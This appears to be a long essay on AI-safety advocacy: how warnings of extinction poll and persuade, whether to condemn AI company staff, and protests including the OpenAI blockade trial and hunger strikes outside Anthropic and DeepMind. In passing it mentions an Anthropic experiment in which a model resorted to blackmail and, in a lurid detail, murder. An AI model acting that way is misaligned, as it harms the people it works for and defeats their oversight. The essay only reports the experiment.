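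Seismic's participants also chose the messages they thought would move them, so their choices could be equally misleading. But the Facebook trial gives little support for campaigning on extinction, because its successful messages concerned things like floods near people's homes, much the sort of concrete, local harm that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. Engaging with a Facebook post also takes little effort, so it is more like the sharing in the study of 63 countries than the effortful task.

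Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured political action on a large scale by recording signatures on Change.org petitions in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The subject was AI's effect on jobs and the economy, but researchers could use the same method to compare a blunt warning of extinction with a restrained one.

### What people agree with and what they think of first

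People answer polls on extinction very differently depending on whether the pollster mentions AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes polls that used the 2023 extinction statement, which invites people to agree that a serious danger deserves attention. Other polls use an open question, so people have to think of the danger themselves. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) both cover polls that asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years.

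| Question | Respondents | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | US voters, YouGov, July 2023 | 70% agreed |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | US public, Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 59% agreed |
| What are the three likeliest causes of extinction? | US adults, Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 12% named AI |
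| What are the three likeliest causes of extinction? | British adults, Rethink Priorities, 2024 | 9% named AI |
| What are the three likeliest causes of extinction? | US adults, Existential Risk Observatory, late 2026 | 34% named AI |

In 2023, then, roughly five to six times as many Americans would agree with the statement as would think of AI unprompted. Of those who rejected it in Rethink Priorities' research, 36% said other problems were more important, and many mentioned climate change. In the British survey, 58% listed climate change as a likely cause of extinction and 42% listed nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

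The figure rose to 34% from 24% in December 2025 and 7% three years before that. The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed only 300 people, recruited through Prolific, and considers the trend more meaningful than the exact number. It tentatively attributes the latest increase to faster AI progress and the summer's heavily reported incidents. If that is right, events caused much of the shift that advocates hope to achieve with their messages, which would fit what Engagious saw when it told people about the Hugging Face incident.

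People can list a danger without wanting politicians to deal with it first. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When Seismic asked specifically about AI, 60% were concerned about its effect on human relationships and 57% about jobs. Existential risk came last among the concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

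People can rank extinction low and still care about it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should spend far more on preventing extinction from any cause, and the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. Someone who thinks this can sincerely agree that AI deserves global attention and still vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

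Polls can also show large majorities in favor of strong policies. In March 2026, a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign statement, found that 69% of respondents would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controlled. Only 9% disagreed. The proposal sounds reasonable to anyone who wants AI to be safe, and it does not mention anything people would lose by waiting. The campaign had also asked respondents to choose between a vision of AI policy based on human control and accountability and one based on speed and minimal regulation. They might have responded differently to a choice between medical progress and delay. The poll shows broad sympathy for caution, but a politician could not safely infer that 69% of voters would punish him for opposing a ban.

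AI Impacts found that people gave much lower estimates of the risk when they picked from a set of ranges than when they used other formats. The ranges included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable.

Reports conflict on whether public concern about losing control of AI has fallen. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Seismic found a drop from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more talk of extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues, writing for Seismic, say that such concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls, and they cite the same 2025 survey. The two figures may come from different questions. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the reported drop is not good evidence that alarming messages have failed.

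### Reach and persuasion

Campaigners have recently paid to get their warnings in front of more people. Videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. One video that it paid an established creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make videos and other content, and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

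These figures show that paying a creator with a large audience is a very effective way to reach that audience. They don't measure whether viewers changed their minds, remembered the argument a week later or contacted a legislator. The comparison with ControlAI's own channel mostly reflects the size of the creators' existing audiences, and a sponsored video about something else might have done just as well. ControlAI could measure persuasion by showing the video to a random half of a survey panel and questioning everyone some weeks later.

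Alarming titles seem to attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told fellow creators that his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment had flopped at first. He found a more lurid detail in the company's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views. He changed only the title, so the example is closer to a test of what people click on than most, though YouTube's recommendations can revive an old video for other reasons.

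Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, made the paid episode for ControlAI and has also interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he has had far more exposure to the argument than most of his viewers. He told the newspaper that he takes all the competing views seriously but leans towards thinking "it’s silly to think AI would kill us".

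## Should advocates morally condemn AI companies and their staff?

Advocates can warn about extinction without accusing anybody. Those who also want to pass judgment can claim, in increasing order of strength, that building superintelligence is dangerous, that it is wrong, that the people doing it are to blame, or that those people are enemies. Each claim needs support that the milder ones do not provide.

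Some AI company employees accept that their work is dangerous but deny that it is wrong. Drake, who works at Anthropic on making its models more capable, said in a discussion of Geoffrey Miller's *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...* (2025) that he thinks his work reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but that he sees about a 25% chance it is a "horrible mistake". Judgments about this work depend on moral views as well as forecasts. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that somebody who cared only about people alive today would have a much weaker reason to slow AI development, since powerful AI might cure ageing in time to save them. He rejects that view because he thinks future people matter.

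Blame is harder to establish, because people can do harm without realising it. A commenter named Ben answered that the law sometimes holds companies liable for harm their products cause even if they followed every safety procedure. Drake granted that one could reasonably accuse AI company staff of negligence or wilful ignorance. Calling them enemies goes further, since people don't usually expect to reach agreements with enemies.

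### The case for stigma

*A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (Miller, 2023) gives the fullest account of how condemnation might work. Miller, a psychology professor, argued that forecasters had neglected public anger when they estimated the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost any mental task. If the public came to see AI research as evil, he expected many researchers to leave, because they are used to admiration and most could find well-paid work in fields such as gaming or cybersecurity. He also expected investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons to avoid AI, and suppliers to drop AI companies to protect their own reputations. Governments would then find it easier to pass laws, and citizens would report people who broke them.

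In 2023 Miller took no position on whether such a backlash would be good, but by 2025 he was calling for one. Replying to Soares's appeal for courage, he wrote that advocates should also be willing to "label other people evil when they're doing evil things". He argued that parents denounce anybody who threatens their children, so people who say AI threatens all children but refuse to denounce its builders will seem insincere. Soares makes a similar argument about advocates who follow a dire warning with a mild request.

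Miller's examples of successful stigma include slavery, landmines, chemical weapons and human cloning. In most of these cases, people could see the victims. Countries banned chemical weapons after mustard gas killed soldiers, whereas no superintelligence has killed anyone. Cloning is a better precedent because the public condemned it in advance, but it offered far less money and military power than AI does. Miller also leaves out failed campaigns, so his list cannot show how often stigma works.

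A commenter called Knight cited nuclear weapons as a case where stigma had failed. Physicists ostracised Edward Teller, who championed the hydrogen bomb, but Knight said this was because Teller had helped strip Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance. Miller replied that the peace movement's stigma had helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Knight found Miller's examples partly persuasive, but noted that campaigns against weapons and tobacco had targeted companies and leaders, not researchers. Stigma against ordinary technical staff is therefore largely untested.

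Knight also warned that a small movement that calls other people evil starts a "moral-duel". Onlookers have to decide who the villain is, and they may well choose the accuser, as he thought they had with militant vegans. Another commenter pointed out that most people eat meat, so an attack on meat-eating accuses them too, whereas very few people build superintelligence. Miller added that polls already show widespread concern about AI. They do, but someone can agree that AI risk should be a global priority without agreeing that an engineer at Google is evil.

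Even widespread anger might not focus on the most serious dangers. In his 2023 essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, Miller expected job losses, sexual chatbots and violent misuse to set off the backlash. A commenter replied that most of the danger lies elsewhere, and predicted that the outrage would not produce the global measures needed to slow AI much. Miller hoped for "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for decades without anybody getting hurt. Another opponent of AGI doubted that anyone could control stigma so precisely.

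### Naming individuals

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US condemns people by name. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, formerly of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He explained at length why he was doing so despite seeing a significant probability that such companies' technology would destroy humanity's future. Elmore's comment was "Sellout". The interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt some understanding for Carlsmith, but her comment made him ask whether he had been too forgiving.

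In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the podcast host Liron Shapira told Elmore that public critics should give people the benefit of the doubt. She refused, saying "The benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on", because anybody who waits for proof of harm may wait until it is too late. She also asks AI company staff to imagine that the world has recognised the danger, paused AI and put the people who built it on trial in an international court. She compares this to the Nuremberg trials, which punished Nazi leaders for crimes that the law had not defined when they committed them. Elmore says she wants people to picture the trial and quit, and that she cares about punishment only as far as it helps prevent the disaster. Shapira thought it would be better to pass a law and then punish those who break it.

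Like Miller, Elmore expects social pressure to work on people who enjoy high status. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she wrote that "It should hurt to work with AI companies", and accused many effective altruists of caring more about belonging to a technical elite than about what happens to the world. A former OpenAI employee largely agreed, saying that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing might kill everyone, and that peer pressure affects even people who think they are immune. If status draws talented people to AI companies, reducing that status could plausibly keep some of them away.

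A critic who accuses individuals has to get the facts right, and Elmore admits to guessing at motives more than the rules of debate allow. She said that one policy writer had joined OpenAI because Anthropic would not hire him, and Shapira pointed out that she didn't know this. Before one protest, her press release wrongly said that OpenAI had violated its charter, when it had changed a usage policy. She was horrified and corrected the error, but a fellow activist still accused her of misleading people.

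### Critch's case against promoting enmity

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and once worked at MIRI, thinks some activists are making catastrophe more likely. He explained why in March 2026 in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*. He had already asked for "less vilification of OpenAI" in the full title of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*.

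Critch argues that promoting enmity leads to conflict, and conflict leads to catastrophe. He distinguishes enmity from conflict, which can be constructive because the two parties may still be looking hard for a deal that suits both. Enemies mostly don't look for such a deal. If each side believes it must destroy the other to get what it wants, it is more likely to try.

Critch uses "promoting" enmity to mean drawing attention to it in ways that make it more likely. People can do this without lying, and even without disliking anybody, because the effect depends on how often they mention the hostility and to whom. His example is a speaker called Alice, who knows of two groups in a tense and dangerous relationship.

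| How strongly Alice promotes enmity | What she does |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | Someone asks her in private whether the groups' leaders hate each other, and she says she isn't sure or would rather leave it to them to answer. |
| Minimally | She tells one colleague, who has no connection to either group, that they basically do. |
| Weakly | She tells a few colleagues who are connected to the groups. |
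| Moderately | At a meeting involving both groups, she says they obviously want to destroy each other. |
| Strongly | In a prominent social media post, she tells one leader that the other hates him and wants to destroy him. |

Critch guessed that perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity around AI to some degree, but most of his examples came from private conversations he thought it impolite to repeat. His public example was a message on X from Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, whose department was in a dispute with Anthropic. Yudkowsky told Hegseth that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubted this, and found it strange that none of the top-ranked replies asked whether promoting enmity between military leaders and AI developers was helpful.

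One commenter read the message as a warning to politicians in general that AI executives see them as an obstacle. Critch agreed that telling people about their enemies can help them, but he didn't think Yudkowsky was doing that. Yudkowsky had criticised both sides in other posts and had called Hegseth's position even worse than Amodei's, so Critch thought the message turned the two camps against each other. Another reader suggested that a fight between the government and the companies might slow AI down, but thought it more likely that officials would restrict the developers' own safety measures in the name of sovereignty. Nobody offered evidence that the message had changed anything, and Hegseth's department was at odds with Anthropic anyway.

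Critch's chain is plausible but incomplete. He gives no case in which hostile words caused a conflict over AI, and he says only that this pathway exists, leaving open whether the benefits of frank discussion outweigh it. The second link also depends on who is fighting. Hostility between rival companies, or between the United States and China, could easily speed up a race to superintelligence, but hostility between voters and AI companies might produce regulation.

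### What Critch's critics replied

Several people answered that enmity can be one-sided, and that a group may be worse off for staying friendly if it hasn't noticed that another group already treats it as an enemy. Activists who denounce AI companies often believe the public is in this position. One commenter went further and argued that the weaker side should hit back, because a stronger party that has faced no consequences for its hostility will then have a reason to negotiate.

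Anger can also be useful when nobody is malicious. If a company sincerely but wrongly believes that its work will benefit everyone, the people it endangers may protect themselves better by being furious about its negligence than by treating the matter as a polite disagreement. "Enmity makes people act hard and fast," another commenter wrote. Someone replied that an angry group may waste effort on hostile acts that achieve little, find it harder to show the company its mistake, and provoke the company into crushing it.

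One commenter raised a different objection, that avoiding the subject distorts the truth. The commenter thought Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman plainly have a relationship that goes beyond ordinary competition. But policymakers hold summits and researchers write plans on the assumption that the two can cooperate. If people who know better keep quiet to avoid promoting enmity, those plans will rest on a mistake. Critch's scale partly allows for this, since an adviser who privately warns a few planners would promote enmity only weakly. But a plan that many people rely on may need public criticism, which Critch would count as stronger promotion.

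The angriest reply was that people trying to cause serious harm "need to be stopped". Its writer saw no possible compromise with anyone who insists on building something likely to destroy humanity, and said those who won't stop voluntarily "absolutely are enemies". Others pointed out that countries at war still negotiate and sometimes sign treaties that help both sides. One suggested using peaceful compromise if it gets the builders to stop and force if that works better, and the first writer fully agreed. The need to stop someone therefore doesn't settle whether hostility is the best way to stop them.

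### Condemning the act

Some people would condemn the work harshly without declaring the workers evil. TsviBT, a LessWrong user who replied to Miller's plea, approved of telling a researcher "The work you're doing is evil" but not of calling him an evil person. He cited a Talmudic story in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some hooligans and his wife Beruriah tells him to pray instead for an end to their sins. He also had practical reasons, since branding a person as evil makes it harder for him to change his mind gradually and for the two groups to negotiate. TsviBT still thought that some people are evil, and he applied the word to several prominent figures in AI.

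Ben takes a similar position. He believes that most people at the big AI companies are contributing to "the worst atrocity in human history", and he thinks it would probably be reasonable for a body such as the United Nations to try to prosecute and imprison nearly all of them. But he won't call them all evil, because he thinks many would not do terrible things in other circumstances. He also fears being wrong, since a critic can't simply apologise after persuading others to ostracise somebody.

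In the discussion of Critch's post, one person gave another reason to keep identity out of the criticism. An engineer repeatedly called a murderer may come to think of himself as a bad person and feel free to do other bad things. A friend who might have talked him into quitting may also decide that he cannot be persuaded. The same person suggested that "mass manslaughterer" would be more accurate because it does not imply intent to kill. An opponent replied that it would still be a win if an engineer stopped building superintelligence but then felt free to do lesser wrongs.

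Miller considers the softer wording a euphemism. He says advocates and developers have talked respectfully for a decade, while AI became more capable much faster than it became safer. He also argues that people naturally judge other people as well as their acts, and that when an industry pays its staff enough to ignore their qualms, the evil becomes "very individual". Miller may be right about how people judge, but an advocate can hold someone responsible for a choice without claiming to know their whole character. The advocate would then have much less to retract if that person quit.

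Advocates who assign blame must also decide how widely to spread it. At the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, Miller asked his audience to treat developers of superintelligence as "betrayers of our species". He also listed rationalists, the community around LessWrong, among those who put their faith in superintelligence. In the discussion of *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Kaj Sotala objected that the speech demonised many of the people who had worked hardest on AI safety. A participant in *Then, what should those people actually do with that knowledge?* supported stigmatising people who work on frontier AI, but not those who make self-driving cars or are trying to stop AI.

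### When condemnation gives leverage: an illustration

A simple bargaining model, with invented numbers, helps show when condemnation could change a company's conduct. Suppose a group of advocates wants an AI company to change a practice. The company can ignore them, the two sides can settle, or they can fight. A higher number means a better outcome for that side.

| Outcome | Company | Advocates |
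| --- | --- | --- |
| The company ignores the advocates | 4 | 0 |
| They settle | 3 | 3 |
| They fight | 1 | −1 |

If the advocates pose no threat, the company ignores them, because ignoring them is worth 4 to it and settling is worth 3. If it knows that ignoring them will bring a fight, which is worth only 1, it settles. But if the advocates will fight whatever it does, it gets 1 either way and has no reason to settle. Condemnation therefore gives advocates leverage only if the company can end it by changing its conduct.

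The company may also be unsure what the advocates will do. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that they will fight if ignored. Ignoring them is then worth 2.2 on average (40% of 4 plus 60% of 1), and a settlement that reliably brought peace would be worth 3. But if the company sees a 40% chance that they will fight even after it settles, settling is also worth only 2.2 (60% of 3 plus 40% of 1). If it thinks that chance is higher than 40%, it will ignore them.

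A fight also leaves the advocates worse off than being ignored, so the company may think their threat to fight is a bluff. Anger makes the threat more believable, since angry people will often accept harm to themselves to punish somebody. But it can also make advocates less willing to stop after the company has changed, which would remove the company's incentive to change.

Miller and Elmore both leave room for leniency. Miller would offer redemption to staff who quit and blow the whistle, though only after months of shame and ostracism. Elmore says leniency could be "an important bargaining chip" for securing cooperation with later safety efforts. But a word like "traitor" is harder to withdraw than a complaint about a particular decision. A company also faces many groups of critics at once, and satisfying one won't placate them all.

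The model doesn't cover every use of condemnation. Some advocates want a complete halt, which a company might find worse than a fight, so a settlement may be impossible. Stigma could still deter recruits or persuade voters to support a law, and neither would require the company's consent.

### The quarrel over Anthropic

Anthropic talks about safety more than its rivals do, and it attracts some of the fiercest criticism from people who fear extinction from AI. Elmore calls it the "final boss", after the last and hardest opponent in a video game. She thinks it has largely taken over effective altruism by hiring the movement's people and supplying much of its money and status. She says its staff excuse themselves with the "Anthropic defense", saying that they wish nobody were building such AI but that somebody less careful would build it if they didn't. She objects that this lets them invent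 the alternative they judge themselves against. Bensinger also criticizes the company for its bland public language.

If Elmore is right, a careful company could do more harm to the campaign for a pause than a reckless one, because it convinces worried people that they can build superintelligence responsibly. Others argue that attacking Anthropic weakens one of the best hopes if nobody stops the race. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals could overtake it. Drake roughly agrees. He thinks working on capabilities at Anthropic reduces the risk, but the same work at other AI labs is probably quite bad for the world.

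The bargaining example suggests a problem for each side. If critics condemn Anthropic as much as they condemn a company that ignores safety, their criticism gives Anthropic no reason to do better than that company. But if critics spare companies that talk about safety, any company can escape criticism with little effort. Critics could avoid both problems by basing their complaints on conduct. Drake himself thinks it "fine and good" to direct moral criticism at companies that go back on commitments and at people who make cowardly statements to win favour.

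Drake objects to the word "evil", which he thinks will sound disingenuous to anybody who has met the staff. He wrote that the world would be much safer if evil people were the only ones who could end it. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that he doubted stigma would work and that the discussion of Miller's plea did not make him want to engage with those who favoured it. He was especially angry about comparisons with Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust, in which much of Barak's extended family was killed. But he also said that he follows LessWrong to hear other views and had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so the insult seems to have repelled him more than the warning. In the discussion of *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a safety researcher at an AI company asked critics to remember "before concluding corruption" that he might simply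 disagree with them.

These reactions give advocates a reason to avoid Nazi comparisons when addressing people they hope to persuade. They don't show whether stigma works, because they come from a few people who chose to stay in their jobs and answer their critics online. Someone who turned down a job offer because friends disapproved probably wouldn't appear in such a discussion. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and condemned it, but his resignation doesn't show that outside condemnation caused it. Researchers could learn more by showing some machine-learning students messages about danger and others messages about blame, then recording which companies they later apply to.

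Some people who condemn AI staff aren't trying to persuade them. The commenter who called them enemies thought each resignation would delay superintelligence only by the difference in skill between the person who left and the replacement, because other people would line up for any job that paid millions. Elmore still wants staff to quit, but she now spends more of her effort on elected officials. In 2026 she moved from San Francisco to Washington, where PauseAI US helps voters talk to their representatives.

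## How far should protest go?

PauseAI's code of conduct requires members to obey the law, and its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, calls the movement "extremely peaceful". Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI but founded Stop AI because they wanted to use civil disobedience, the deliberate and non-violent breaking of laws (Morgan, 2026). Opponents of the AI companies have since chained an office door, occupied a lobby and gone on hunger strike.

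These protests have not visibly changed what any company does. The dispute is therefore mostly about indirect effects, such as whether the protests make the public take the danger seriously and whether they help or hurt the advocates who talk to officials.

### The OpenAI blockade and the necessity defence

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters shut and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

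Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who helps lead the group, became its first member to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that she planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses an illegal act committed to prevent a more serious harm. In California, a defendant must show, among other things, that there was an emergency and that she had no adequate legal alternative.

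Stop AI also wanted to use the trial to publicize its cause. In November 2025 an investigator walked on stage at a public event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena. The group announced that the trial would be the first time in history that "a jury of normal people" considered the threat of extinction. A court quashed the subpoena the next month.

In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing, unlawful assembly and other offences. The jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, according to the Israeli report *הראשונה בעולם* ("The First in the World", ynet, 2026). A juror could believe that AI might kill everyone and still convict, because Kaufmyn could have protested lawfully a few feet away and because chaining a door doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Anyone who blockades an office and pleads necessity will face the same two problems.

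Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she might get 30 days. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported that she got 14. Her jail term attracted more attention than her trial. About 20 Stop AI members held a press conference before her first hearing, but Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to attend in response to the press release. After she was sentenced, news sites in the Middle East covered her story, and the American news programme Democracy Now! introduced her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against the development of AI. The sentence brought publicity, but her age and the novelty of the case helped, and later jail terms will lack that novelty.

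### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September 2025, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk and call for an end to the technology's development. Amodei had already largely met the demand for an acknowledgement by signing the 2023 extinction statement.

A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started a fast outside Google DeepMind's London offices with another protester, Denys Sheremet. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. He told Dazed he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis "might actually do,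 or agree to, in the next couple of weeks".

Asking for a conditional promise was sensible. Such a promise requires almost nothing of a company until its rivals make one too, so a chief executive who says he fears the race would find it awkward to refuse. Hassabis could also say nothing. Trazzi reported that a close colleague had passed on his letter, but neither DeepMind nor Anthropic responded to the strikes.

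Trazzi ended his fast within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, *The San Francisco Standard* (2025) reported. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days and said he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". *Business Insider*, *Futurism* and *The Verge* covered the strikes.

### Marches, an occupation and another fast

Trazzi later helped organise Stop the AI Race. In March 2026 the group brought nearly 200 people to Anthropic's headquarters, and they marched from there to the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, making similar demands at each. Futurism reported Trazzi's claim that it was the biggest AI safety protest yet held in the United States, which would mean that every earlier one had drawn fewer than 200 people.

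On 10 August, students who were mainly worried about things other than extinction took a more confrontational approach. More than 30 of them occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They unfurled a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The organisers were the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which campaigns against AI companies (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). They were urging politicians in more than 20 states to "Dump Big Tech". Raya Gupta, one of the student organisers, said her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water or any political power, but she did not mention extinction.

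The AI safety community was much more involved on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company two months before. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The organisers, Ban RSI, wrote on their web page *Their IPO. Our lives* that the next generation of AIs "must not be put towards AI research". They also quoted Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company had told investors of concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

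By the afternoon most of the crowd had left, and some of those who remained blocked the front doors. Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026).

Four days later Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike at the same building. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that his demands include that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", stop developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if Anthropic met any one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), so the company would not have to meet the demands that sound impossible. The mildest known condition is that it warn its roughly 250 million users that AI might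 kill everyone.

On 2 December, Callender was on the tenth day of his hunger strike. Others have fasted briefly in solidarity, and several joined him in not eating on Thanksgiving. Callender says the Anthropic employees he has talked to were sympathetic. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that he also said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go beyond 40 days, and that he may move on to OpenAI.

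### Should conduct match the emergency?

People who support these tactics think the public notices how those giving a warning behave. In September 2025 the London strikers called the situation an emergency and asked how anyone could expect their communities to respond properly if the people warning them didn't treat it as one. On this view, an advocate who says that everyone may die and then goes back to a normal working week gives listeners good reason to think he doesn't mean it. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described the same gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures.

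A hunger strike is more convincing than a speech because few people would go without food for a month to warn about AI unless they believed it was dangerous. The strike is good evidence that they are sincere, but poor evidence that they are right, since people have starved themselves for all sorts of causes.

It also matters who is fasting. Reichstadter had gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in April 2022 and had spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge that June to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. To an observer who knows this, his fast shows that he is brave and committed, but not that AI frightens him more than other things have. The public may learn more from Coxon's resignation, because he knew the company from the inside and gave up his job there.

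The argument that behaviour should match belief also sets no limit on how far protest should go. If a hunger strike fits the emergency better than a march, somebody might think that sabotage fits it better still. Almost everyone who makes the argument rejects violence, and had to say so again after the attack on Sam Altman's home. But the argument itself doesn't rule violence out, so the rule against it has to rest on morality or on a judgment about what works. Once advocates accept that they should choose tactics by what works, a calm lobbyist can claim to take the emergency as seriously as a hunger striker does.

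### Objections to the hunger strikes

Critics inside the community thought the strikers had not worked out how fasting would lead to safer AI. One of them, discussing Reichstadter's strike on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a hunger strike can either force an opponent to give in or draw attention to a problem. He said Anthropic would not stop building AI because one man was hungry. He thought the strike was very unlikely to draw attention to the problem either, because AI safety was not close to becoming a major public issue and Anthropic was not even the best-known company involved. He expected the strike to reach mostly effective altruists and rationalists who already agreed, and suspected that it also served to show loyalty to the movement's radicals.

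He was right about coercion, but the press coverage shows that he underestimated the audience, since it reached readers of *The Verge*, who are not all effective altruists. Nobody measured whether the coverage changed their minds, though, and a reader can remember that a man starved himself outside an office without remembering why. The point about timing has weakened since 2025, because polling suggests that more Americans now think of AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction and might recognise what a striker is talking about.

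Another critic was frustrated because he thought the strikers were risking their lives because of bad reasoning. He wanted the community to assume that most people who decide to sacrifice themselves have made a mistake, especially when others who share their values think so. This seems a wise rule for a movement whose members believe the world may end soon, since almost any personal sacrifice looks small by comparison.

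A LessWrong post from the time, *Action is better than inaction; but please stop and think*, urges activists to spend more than five minutes on their theory of change, meaning how their action is supposed to produce its result. One reader replied that the hunger strikers did not seem to be risking their lives. He agreed that the movement needs people who do research instead of fasting, but asked why it shouldn't have a few hunger strikers too, since the tactic probably has most effect while hardly anyone is using it. He added that critics who think the strikers should do something else ought to say what it is and why the strikers would be good at it.

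That is a fair challenge, since a filmmaker who can get his cause into several national publications in a week may not have had a better use for the time. But the defence depends on the strikes being safe. One of the strikers said during the fast that they were relatively safe given their length so far, though Trazzi's fainting suggests that the margin of safety was small.

Someone also told the strikers that a hunger strike was a bad tool for anyone who didn't want to make the company's leaders look like villains for refusing. The reply was that every protest implies that its target is doing something wrong. This is true, but a hunger strike also makes the target seem responsible for the striker's health. Callender is free to go home and eat, whereas many famous hunger strikers, such as the British suffragettes, were prisoners, and their governments really were responsible for keeping them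 alive.

A company also has a strong reason not to give in to a hunger strike, because other people would then fast for other demands. Callender's conditions partly address this by including one that Anthropic could meet without obvious harm to itself. But if Anthropic wanted to warn its users, it would probably prefer to do so when nobody was fasting outside, so that it didn't appear to be yielding.

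### Can a protest be too friendly?

In *The pro-Anthropic protest* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli was encouraged by the November rally, which he called energetic and well attended for something planned only a couple of days in advance, but he thought it was far too kind to Anthropic. Several signs would have meant nothing to a passer-by. One read "What did METR see?", a reference to an organisation that tests AI models, and another read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". Tadepalli thought such signs treated Anthropic as an ally to be scolded, and that a reporter would see the rally as an internal squabble.

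Tadepalli was most struck by a speaker who shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that he meant recursive self-improvement (RSI). "It took a powerful moment and pulled its punch," Tadepalli wrote. This complaint is less convincing. The organisers wanted a ban on using AI to build better AI, which is a large demand but narrower than closing Anthropic, and the speaker was correcting a false impression. A crowd may prefer the shorter slogan, but a group that lets its supporters cheer for something it doesn't want will have trouble explaining its demands to legislators later.

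The friendliness had a purpose, since someone trying to persuade Anthropic's employees has good reason to show that he understands their position. Raemon, a LessWrong writer who announced beforehand that he would attend, addressed much of his post, *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (2026), to them. He called the company's leaders extremely overconfident about managing RSI safely and its political advocacy far too weak, but he also credited Amodei with real convictions and did not completely rule out that the company's plan was a good one. He thought employees should seriously consider using their time and influence to argue with their leaders or to tell politicians that laws are needed to stop every company from pursuing RSI.

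Tadepalli answers that sympathetic employees will understand a harsher protest. He helped to organise the 2022 graduate student strike at the University of California. Many students liked their supervisors and worried about damaging the relationship. The organisers told them the dispute was with the university and kept the message strong, and the professors he spoke to understood.

The comparison only partly fits. The students could pressure the university by refusing to work, so they did not need to persuade their supervisors. Protesters outside Anthropic have no labour to withdraw, and changing the minds of people inside is one of the few ways they could affect the company directly. However, Tadepalli quotes a *New York Times* article reporting that Amodei had urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. If staff follow that advice, signs written for them will not reach them.

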